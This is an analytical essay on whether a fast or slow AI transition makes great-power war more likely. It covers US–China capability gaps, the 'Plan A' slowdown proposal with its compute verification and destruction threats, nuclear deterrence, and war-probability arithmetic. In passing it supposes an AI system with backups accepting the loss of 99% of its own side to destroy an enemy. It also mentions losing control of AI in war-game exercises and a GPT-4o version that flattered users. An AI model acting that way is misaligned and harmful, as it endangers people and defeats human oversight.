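The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap is 8 points on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap may have widened slightly.

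Other measures give a longer delay. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But it also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the outside services that testers use to run open models can make them perform worse. The delay is also measured against the closed model that an open one has just matched, which may be much weaker than the best closed model. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time scored 60.

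These figures also roughly indicate the gap between the United States and China, because American companies make the leading closed models and Chinese companies make many of the strongest open ones, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because companies in both countries may have better unreleased models.

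A lead of four to eight months is within Kokotajlo's original range of four months to three years, but the short end of that range applies only if progress is 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. If that revolution took roughly a century, the same process would take about a year at 100 times the speed and about a decade at ten times. Only the decade-long transition is slow, and it would require a lead of about three years, well beyond today's lead in models.

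### A short lead in models and a long lead in hardware

A country can be only months ahead in models and still be years ahead in compute. Published research and open models let a follower catch up quickly in software, but catching up in compute requires building chip factories and data centres. Sytsma reports that chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and data centres take 1.25 to 5.5 years. In his simulations, a hardware gap takes about two to seven years to halve without intervention.

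With more compute, the leader can run more copies of a model that both sides have, and so do more work with it. But the leader in compute might not lead in production. The United States might have better models and more chips while China has more of the factories that make robots. Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

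Whether a hardware lead becomes permanent depends heavily on how much of its extra income the leader puts back into hardware. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the lead in Sytsma's model grows if

$$\beta\mu>\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of that reinvestment and $\lambda_h$ is the rate at which the hardware gap would change by itself. (The condition assumes that the gaps would otherwise close.) Suppose again that the gaps in technology and hardware would each close at 20% a year. If $\mu$ is 0.01, which corresponds to spending about 1% of GDP on AI infrastructure, $\beta$ would have to exceed 3.8, far above the maximum of 1 that Sytsma considers. If $\mu$ is 0.1, or about 10% of GDP, $\beta$ has to exceed only 0.2.

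Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was a few tenths of a percent of GDP in late 2025, and Sytsma calls 10% of GDP a wartime level of mobilisation. At close to today's level of spending, a lead in compute could last for years but would probably not grow by this route alone. Fear of a war might persuade governments to spend enough to make the lead grow, even if the war never came.

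## The view that speed is the greater danger and a slower transition makes war less likely

On this view, war becomes more likely when the balance of power shifts faster than leaders can adapt, and a slower transition gives them time to keep the peace. Governments that spend at wartime levels to stay ahead in AI may bring on the war they fear. Proponents of this view have to explain why the extra years would prevent more wars than they make possible, and how rivals could slow down together when competition pushes each of them to go faster.

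### How rapid change could lead to war

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Rapid change could cause a war by leaving no settlement that both sides would accept and trust, or by leaving leaders too little time to find one that exists.

States keep many of their promises because they expect to deal with each other again, and a state that starts a nuclear war can expect nuclear retaliation. But if AI let one state get so far ahead that nobody could retaliate, nothing would hold it to its promises. A rival that was behind might fight before that happened. Even the leading state might attack if new weapons favoured attackers so strongly that it feared what a weaker rival could build.

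Leaders can also fail to reach a settlement even when one is available. Faster research gives each state more military secrets, and a state may be unable to prove its strength without showing its rival how to counter it. Officials would have to judge weapons that did not exist a year earlier, under stress and with no similar cases to learn from. If people see AI as a contest between nations, pride may lead them to reject an agreement that limits sovereignty, even if it would make everyone safer.

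Extra time helps most with negotiating a settlement. American and Soviet negotiators took about two and a half years to agree on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. If military technology had moved ten times as fast, they would have signed it after 25 years' worth of weapons development, and its terms might already have been useless.

A slower transition by itself does less to prevent war when there is no settlement that rival states would accept. It lets the state that is behind copy the leader, which keeps leads small. But if the technology will eventually allow a strike that reliably destroys a rival's ability to retaliate, delay only postpones the danger, unless states use the time to agree on how to share power. Sharing the income from AI might not be enough, because many governments value power for its own sake.

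Rapid change could raise the expected risk of war even if it is just as likely to make peace more secure, for instance through AI that helps diplomats or verifies treaties. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and AI is equally likely to raise it tenfold or cut it tenfold. The expected risk is then the average of 10% and 0.1%, which is about 5% a year, or about five times the original risk.

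Against this stands the risk of an unrelated war, which grows with every extra year. Let the hazard rate of such a war be $h$, and suppose that stretching a two-year transition to $T$ years removes all danger of a war over AI. War becomes less likely overall only if the chance of a war over AI in the two-year transition was greater than

$$1-(1-h)^{T-2}.$$

At the same illustrative rate of 2% a year, the threshold is about 15% for a ten-year transition and 30% for a twenty-year one. The argument for going slowly therefore holds only if speed carries a large risk, or if the slowdown also makes unrelated wars less likely.

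### Racing and cutting corners

Miles Brundage opposes Sarah Kreps's case for moving faster. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the pace and complexity of unrestrained competition would make international crises likely. He expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

Brundage argues that the rewards for being first lead developers to skip some safety work, because it takes time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside experts got a few days or weeks to test new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that testers had become more efficient. But if that fully explained the change, companies would have fixed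 more of the known faults before release, and OpenAI still had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

These examples show that companies hurry, but not how that hurry could lead to war. Brundage argues that armed forces will adopt systems built in the same hurry, where mistakes would have far worse consequences. Governments may be more careful with weapons than companies are with consumer products. Brundage, like Karl Mueller, also fears that a state might attack a rival that it expects will soon be able to disarm it. A rapid series of breakthroughs would make that expectation more plausible.

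Haste also leads to poor security. RAND experts found that leading companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers, so a reckless government could steal a careful developer's model. But theft also keeps leads short, which should make the trailing state less desperate.

### A slowdown by agreement

Brundage wants strict safety and security standards that states adopt and verify worldwide. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail how the United States and China could do something similar. In its "Plan A" scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

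Plan A only just counts as a slow transition. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. The economy doubles about every year. The plan does prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster.

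Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a co-author, explains how the verification would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A few companies design advanced chips and a few factories make them, so the two governments begin by taking joint control of the supply. They then trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The scenario estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

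If China hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips, its secret project would have about one sixty-sixth of the compute in its declared data centres. The authors calculate that the project would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks it could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's huge data centres to do so within months, which would make an agreement more urgent. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

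A much more efficient learning algorithm would weaken the whole system, because small clusters of chips would be enough to develop advanced AI. A commenter in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement proposed making it a crime to spread advanced AI research. One of the plan's authors was open to this if there were enough political support, but worried that it would leave the public less able to judge whether AI was safe.

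Plan A requires companies to publish their research, including model designs and training methods. Trained models and customer conversations stay private. Rivals could see a dangerous experiment as soon as it began, whereas monthly inspections would leave a month for cheating.

Publication also lets other companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo admits that this is a serious concession to China, since America would give up its lead in algorithms. In return, America keeps its lead in compute in the scenario.

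The spread of AI is the main reason to expect less war under Plan A. A state that can keep up has less cause to fear that a rival will soon dominate it. Alexander notes that unequal growth could revive this fear. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 150% a year while the other grows at 100%, the first will be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A therefore caps growth and confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

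Kokotajlo claims that the plan "mostly prevents" the reasons for war that come from building superintelligence, but not that it solves great-power conflict in general. He also expects each year of cooperation to make the next more likely, because the two economies would lose more if the agreement ended. That might discourage an unrelated war as well. But trade between the United States and China already gives both much to lose, and people still worry about a war over Taiwan.

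### What happens if the agreement breaks down

An agreement that allows more data centres would also let countries race faster if it ended. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is one year from superintelligence when it signs in 2029. By 2033, it might have enough additional compute to be only a month away. He names a war over Taiwan as one event that could end the deal.

According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the harm from the buildup of compute under Plan A depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was coming anyway, a faster one makes little difference. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented one, Plan A could create a danger that would not have existed. More than compute would build up. The paper explains that companies would publish techniques that the agreement forbids them to use, and a state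 that broke the agreement could use them at once. More companies and countries would also be able to join the race.

One proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which lets each side destroy the other's new data centres. American and Chinese chips could each require a regular code from the other country to keep working. As a cruder backup, America could build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China could build its own in a country such as Canada. Each side could then seize the other's data centres without firing missiles at its territory, and the staff would probably wreck the chips before losing them.

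The threat to destroy a rival's compute is weaker than nuclear deterrence, because a government that carried it out would expect to lose its own compute and much of its economy. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer raised this, Kokotajlo accepted that other countries might not dare to act if an American company claimed to have found a safe route to superintelligence and the claim seemed probably right. He still considers that situation better than the present one, because people would have had several years to examine the evidence.

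The signal for action would also be much less clear than a missile launch, a comparison made in the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and the discussion below it. Radar can detect a launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI could even trigger the destruction deliberately, because its rival would lose more.

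Tom Davidson suggests banning new data centres and letting software improve instead, so that if the deal failed, nobody would have a large stock of new chips to race with. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because plentiful compute would let developers use safer but less efficient designs.

A breakdown would not restore the old balance of power. Compute might return to roughly its 2029 level, with America ahead, but China would keep whatever it had learned about algorithms from years of published American research. Even a brief slowdown could change who wins a later race.

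### Settling who decides

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains how each side could watch and punish the other but hardly explains how they would settle a disagreement. In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that covers both countries. More generally, countries in the scenario forbid whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

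The post objects that agreements normally limit what the parties can bargain over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Plan A lacks a tie-breaking rule, and one may be hard to agree on because a rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. If so, the two governments cannot gain time first and settle their relative power later. Before signing, they would have to agree on how much compute each may own, who can shut it down and whose judgement counts when they disagree.

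One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. He argued that even without a better system, open research and the threat of destroying compute would improve on the present situation. Kokotajlo considers the balance of concessions negotiable, with either side able to ask for more compute or other favours.

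That reply gives a reason to prefer Plan A to an unrestricted race but does not show that governments would sign it. The critic answered that the vagueness is itself an obstacle. Leaders would have to accept a definite new risk, that a rival could cripple their economy, to reduce a risk from AI that many of them consider remote.

China may also see no need for a deal. It leads America in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, and Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably believe that time is on their side. According to the reply to the post, whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement, but its rival may then become less interested. Both countries would be most likely to want a deal at the same time if neither knew who would win, or if both feared losing control of their own AI.

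### Keeping an agreement for a decade

An agreement that lasted from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Past arms control agreements have a mixed record. Alexander notes that the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. By his account, the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that Plan A should be completed within a decade or two, so even its supporters do not want the slowdown to last as long as possible.

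Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that either government could carry out its side of the plan. An American president cannot simply order it into effect, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property and the Senate must approve treaties. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but Friedman considers it much less suited to independent audits and radical openness.

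The AI Futures Project has tested its ideas in about 100 role-playing exercises. Around ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two exercises, though, governments limited compute without making research open, learned little about safety, and then lost control of AI after a new administration removed the limits. The exercises show ways a slowdown could fail, but they can't show how likely governments are to agree to one, because the games that went better assumed that both governments were already interested.

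Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

### Moves towards restraint in 2026

Official talks between the United States and China have a poor record. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that their first AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted America to lift its export controls. The Carnegie analysis rejects any deal that would trade chips for Chinese safety commitments. Plan A offers China algorithms rather than chips, but it would probably meet similar resistance because it also gives a rival something valuable in return for promises about safety.

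Some AI companies were also still arguing for an American lead. Anthropic published a paper during President Trump's visit to China that month. According to ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026), the paper warned that the United States must stay ahead because transformative systems could arrive by 2028. A slowdown that let China catch up would end that lead.

Domestic policy in the United States changed more. Trump signed an executive order on AI that included a 30-day review period. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim expected a more ambitious bill to stall, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. Kokotajlo is somewhat encouraged by how quickly the administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a halt to a deployment of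 Anthropic's Claude over fears that users could get round its safeguards.

Kokotajlo now wishes that the scenario had begun with American regulation and brought in China afterwards. He suggests that companies cut the share of their compute used for research and training from perhaps half to 20%, which he guesses would slow progress by 25–50%. The United States could do this without first agreeing with China on their relative power. He expects China to gain only a little ground, because much of its progress comes from copying American ideas. The United States would lose more of its lead if China can make more progress on its own.

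## The view that nuclear deterrence and domestic politics limit what war can decide

On one view, AI will probably not cause a decisive war between great powers, and no such war will settle who controls AI. A state with nuclear weapons can do unbearable harm to an invader, however good the invader's AI is. If AI companies gain power gradually, leaders in Washington and Beijing may worry more about what AI does to politics at home than about each other. By contrast, the case for a negotiated slowdown assumes that a country far ahead in AI could dominate its rivals.

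### What nuclear weapons changed

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could upset the balance of power and make a great-power war more likely. They propose a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that being first would bring such dominance. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI, which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, would do little to help its owner take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state.

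Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that the size of nuclear explosions mattered less than the fact that a state could now destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces, which in turn depended on its population, wealth and allies. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea, 7% as many as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Having thousands more warheads has not even enabled the United States to stop North Korea's weapons programme. By the same reasoning, a state that AGI had made enormously rich still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

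Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, decided by strength and skill. He compares confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the result depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger. War remains possible, and nuclear war becomes more likely the more both sides care about the dispute. Taiwan is one of Fearon's examples.

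To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its rival or a near-perfect defence against retaliation.

### Why a disarming strike would remain a gamble

To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose this took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success. The chance that all of them worked would be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. With 99.99% reliability at each step, it would be about 90%, still leaving a one-in-ten chance of retaliation. The attacker could aim several weapons at each target, but that would not help against a launcher it had failed to find.

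These numbers are invented. Fearon argues that nobody could know the real ones, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. AGI might run better simulations, but a government would struggle to tell whether they were accurate or badly misleading.

Submarines are especially hard to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that seawater blocks radar and that only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find them by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of their wakes. But a navy can jam sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as a decoy. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing just one could make an attack disastrous for the attacker.

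Many of the defences Fearon lists do not require AGI. Decoys multiply the number of objects that an attacker must track. Even a superintelligence could not predict which plan a general will choose by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the necessary information. Air gaps, which physically separate a system from outside networks, make command systems much harder to hack, and printed tables of random codes can protect messages. If a cyberattack got through, its effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to attack physically or overthrow the government.

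Fearon has no answer to the possibility that an AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five biggest problems. He objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy could guard against every threat that someone might then imagine.

Deterrence also depends on what the attacker values. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, points out that an AI system with backups might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything. The post's author agrees that such a system would need a smaller lead before attacking, as might an authoritarian government that cared little about its civilians.

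### Why a perfect shield is unlikely

Missile defence has to stop hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably, and distinguish warheads from decoys. Even if it could do both, a rival could deliver its bombs in other ways. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities along drug-trafficking routes, or release underwater drones from merchant ships near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

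Pimpale (2026) challenges this reasoning most directly in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Fearon considers a strike and a shield separately, whereas Pimpale combines them, so the shield has to stop only the missiles that survive the strike. He thinks cost has been the main obstacle. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. But if AI did most of the design and engineering, the leading country could perhaps build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. It could also afford the satellites and underwater drones needed to hunt submarines. Pimpale believes AI could cut military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

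Pimpale's figures do not fully support this. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, but a tenfold cut would only make it equal to the price of a missile. In the accounts he cites from two rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI eliminated this spending, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and bought-in parts. He expects these to become cheaper too, because much of their price also reflects engineering and testing.

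A missile shield also takes time to build, and rivals can watch it being built. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to stop one North Korean missile reliably, because it could not know in advance where the missile would be launched. The American government optimistically estimates that its planned Golden Dome shield will take three years, and even that would give a rival time to build more warheads.

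The length of the transition matters most here. The post observes that Cold War weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to protect its forces against them. The United States might have been tempted to strike first if it had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. In a slow transition, rivals would usually have years to respond. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Lalwani accepts that a fast take-off could change the calculation.

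A temporary advantage may not be enough to tempt a state to try a disarming strike. Winter-Levy notes that at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which then had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. The United States never tried a disarming strike, which would also have had to destroy the Soviet missiles on land.

### AGI on the battlefield

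Nuclear weapons do not prevent every war, so AGI might still give its first owner an advantage in conventional fighting. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects the advantage to be real but easy to overstate.

His first reason is that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, even the best player wins only a third of rounds against somebody who chooses at random. When bold plans succeed, it is often because the enemy reacted badly. The German army that conquered France in 1940 could have been trapped if French and British generals had realised sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes. An AGI might find the best available plan, but that plan would still be a gamble. Early military systems might also have odd weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

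The advantage from speed is also limited. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and even simple nets. A machine that gives one army a large advantage becomes the enemy's most important target, so an army that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing expensive equipment. Fearon similarly suggests that the greatest military benefit may go to the side that uses AGI to make its arms industry much more efficient.

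Fearon guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can detect them. But he allows for exceptions. Better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that could remove every intruder from its own networks while shutting down its enemy's communications could gain a great deal, at least for a while. If both sides could break into each other's systems, neither could trust its own complicated plans to work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

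The evidence from Ukraine comes from two armies with fairly similar technology. It is therefore a good guide to a war in which one side is a few months ahead in AI, but a poor guide to one in which AI has given one side the equivalent of decades of extra weapons research.

Military victory would not guarantee political control. Weisiger expects that an occupied population would resist its new rulers more strongly if it suspected that every message from them contained AI propaganda.

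### Gradual power and domestic conflict

Richard Ngo gives a different reason to doubt that a great-power war will decide who controls AI. He thinks the *AI 2040* scenario overstates both how suddenly AI will become powerful and how much the race with China will matter. Ngo helped to improve the scenario before its publication and then wrote a critique of it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

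He expects the AI industry to accumulate power gradually, so that in ten to twenty years control over AI would matter about as much in world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does today. That growth would be extremely fast by historical standards but would fall far short of world domination. The comparison also suggests that the important struggles would be domestic, because elections and appointments determine who commands the American military, and wars abroad rarely change this.

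Ngo's main evidence is the gap between what AI can do in tests and what it has changed in the world. He argues that someone who saw today's test scores ten or twenty years ago would have expected AI to have transformed politics, science or office work by now. Among the explanations he offers are that models may rely so heavily on memory that their scores exaggerate how well they handle new problems, and that slow steps elsewhere in the economy may hold them back. He favours the explanation that large amounts of intelligence do not automatically add up to progress. Psychology, for example, has employed many brilliant people for decades, but many of its published findings have failed when others repeated the experiments.

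Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He added that using AI to speed up AI research is itself a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. METR's later findings at Anthropic support this point. If that acceleration continues, past delays in the wider economy will be a poor guide to how much power the leading companies can gain.

Ngo also expects AI to disrupt politics in the United States and China well before superintelligence. Republicans fear that AI companies will censor them as social media companies did, while Democrats fear the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. More capable AI would increase both fears. China's leaders could use AI for surveillance, but their citizens could use it to express discontent. Ngo thinks these worries will make both governments cautious. He thinks the United States could have competed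 much harder with the Soviet Union if conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam had not divided it.

But the Cold War is a mixed precedent. Vietnam was a war against communism, and the United States built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads despite its domestic divisions. Fear of domestic opponents could also lead a government to take control of AI companies and push them to go faster. Mowshowitz objects that America and China do distrust each other and that people in Washington already think in terms of a race. Ngo worries that such talk could be self-fulfilling, and compares it to the mathematician John von Neumann's case for a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

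### When leaders misjudge deterrence

Karl Mueller warns that sound deterrence may still fail if leaders believe it is unsound. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also makes Kreps's point that rivals' progress is hard to observe. Pimpale adds that a state that merely expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to build more weapons, prepare to launch them before an enemy's missiles had landed, and target its rival's satellites and chip industry. The danger could therefore begin long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike.

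One reply is that uncertainty also restrains the attacker. Lalwani asks whether an American president would really believe an AI system that reported the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely for similar reasons. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. He proposes that states make their own forces harder to destroy, which they can do without a treaty. Hiding more missiles gives leaders time to think, which they would lose if their states instead prepared to launch sooner.

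This reply is weaker for a state that is falling behind, because fear can drive it to act without being sure of success. But an open attack on a nuclear-armed state that is ahead would invite retaliation, so the weaker state might prefer sabotage or cyberattacks, which carry less risk of nuclear war.

### Wars below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear weapons protect a great power's survival much better than they protect its suppliers. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and a war there could cut off the supply of advanced chips even if neither China nor the United States invaded the other. Confidence in deterrence might even make such a war more likely, because leaders who trust nuclear weapons to prevent an all-out war may feel freer to start a limited one. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox.

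Fearon's auction also implies that an American lead in AI would protect Taiwan less if China cared more about the island than the United States did, because China might then accept more nuclear risk. But hiding and dispersing conventional missiles, as states already do with nuclear ones, would make a quick Chinese victory harder.

Supporters of this view can reply that fear of nuclear war would stop the fighting before either great power could take over AI companies on the other's territory. Their claim that war cannot settle who controls AI still has to be narrower, because a limited war could change who is ahead, perhaps for many years. But the country that fell behind would keep its government, its researchers and the chance to rebuild.

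### Losing influence without losing a war

A country could also use a lead in AI to outgrow its rivals without attacking them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence can only give a state time, which is useless unless the state can develop or deploy its own AI. Russia has a huge nuclear arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. If automated factories multiplied across America and China, Russia would lose most of the influence it gets from oil and trade. It would be left with nuclear threats, which are too drastic for ordinary disputes. A richer rival could then make a series of small demands, none of them worth fighting a nuclear war over.

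This kind of pressure has limits. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. The post concedes that nobody can predict which demand would finally provoke a nuclear response. It cites the Soviet Union as a state that economic pressure helped bring down, but Russia kept its nuclear weapons after the collapse and no foreign power took it over.

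None of this would guarantee a country any control over AI. A country could keep its borders and government and still have to rent AI from abroad on the supplier's terms. The risk is greatest for nuclear states without an AI industry. China has an AI industry, and the post concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's nuclear deterrent even if it reached AGI first.

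## How likely a major war is before the transition is complete

Nuclear deterrence may make war between great powers rare, but even a small yearly risk can make war fairly likely over a long transition. The total probability depends on the yearly risk, the length of the transition, and whether the two affect each other.

### From a yearly risk to the chance of a war

Suppose a major war has a constant hazard rate of $h$ a year. If a year consists of $n$ short periods, the chance of getting through one of them without a war is $1-h/n$, and the chance of getting through $T$ years is that number multiplied by itself $nT$ times. As the periods get shorter, the result approaches $e^{-hT}$. The chance of at least one war is therefore

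$$1-e^{-hT}.$$

At 1% a year, the chance of at least one major war is about 5% over five years and 26% over thirty. The formula in the exposure argument, which allowed for one chance of war each year, gives almost the same results at rates this low.

Over short periods the chance is roughly $h$ times $T$, so doubling the time roughly doubles the risk. Over long periods it grows more slowly, because a war may already have happened before the extra years begin. A constant rate also means that after eighty years of peace, the chance of war in the next year is the same as it was at the start.

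### War and completion as competing events

The formula needs a value for $T$, and nobody knows how long the transition will last. One way round this is to treat completion as a random event too, with its own constant rate $m$, so that the transition takes $1/m$ years on average. The chance that neither event has happened by time $t$ is $e^{-(h+m)t}$. Multiplying by the chance that war starts in the next instant, and adding up over all possible times, gives

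$$P(\text{war first})=\int_0^\infty h\,e^{-(h+m)t}\,dt=\frac{h}{h+m}.$$

With $h$ at 2%, war comes before the transition is complete in 9% of cases if completion takes five years on average, and in 29% if it takes twenty. If 30% of such wars changed who controls AI, the chance of that happening would be about 3% for the shorter transition and 9% for the longer one. All these inputs are illustrative, and the 30% has the least evidence behind it. The example in the exposure argument assumed that one in eight wars would change control, rather than 30%.

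A constant $m$ is unrealistic, since a transition that averages twenty years would then have a 5% chance of finishing in its first year. But dropping this assumption hardly changes the answer. Suppose the transition has four stages that must happen in order, each lasting five years on average. The chance that war comes first is then $1-(0.20/0.22)^4$, or 32%. If the transition lasted exactly twenty years, the chance would be 33%.

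The estimate depends much more on which event ends the race. A war can change the outcome only before it is settled, so $m$ should be the rate at which it becomes settled. If somebody gained an irreversible lead after five years on average, the chance of a major war before then would be 9%, even if machines took another fifteen years to learn the remaining jobs.

### What two centuries of wars suggest

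*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) estimates how often large wars happen from a dataset of 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, each of which killed at least 1,000 people in battle. It tests the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson's idea that wars start at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law, in which small wars are common and enormous ones are rare but always possible. The data fit both parts of the idea, and a new war began somewhere in the world every 1.91 years on average.

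Clauset uses this model to calculate a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million people in battle. That is a chance of about 0.6% a year, or roughly 11% over twenty years.

A war could change who controls AI without being nearly as deadly as the Second World War. On Clauset's fitted curve, wars above a given size are about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size. A war with at least a tenth of the Second World War's battle deaths would therefore have a hazard rate of about 2% a year. Few wars have been that large, so this figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. It also covers wars between any countries, including wars that don't involve both the United States and China. But battle deaths are a poor measure of how a war would affect control of AI. A short war of missiles and ships could wreck Taiwan's chip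 factories while killing far fewer soldiers than a long land war.

Large wars may also have become less frequent. Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which is the deadliest quarter of wars. One such war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. People often call this calmer period the long peace. *Organized violence as a never-ending story* recounts that Steven Pinker went further in 2011, arguing that the world had become more peaceful over two thousand years, though he admitted that death tolls from earlier centuries are hard to establish.

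To test whether the long peace reflects a real change, Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the dates of the wars but drawing their sizes at random from the whole record. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as calm as the one after 1940. He calculated that large wars would have to stay this rare for about another century before anyone could tell the long peace from luck. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years, and says that a model with information about who fought and why might shorten the wait. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) concludes that the peace may be much more fragile than its proponents think. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also doubted that war was in decline, and stressed how easily a war can still grow once it has started.

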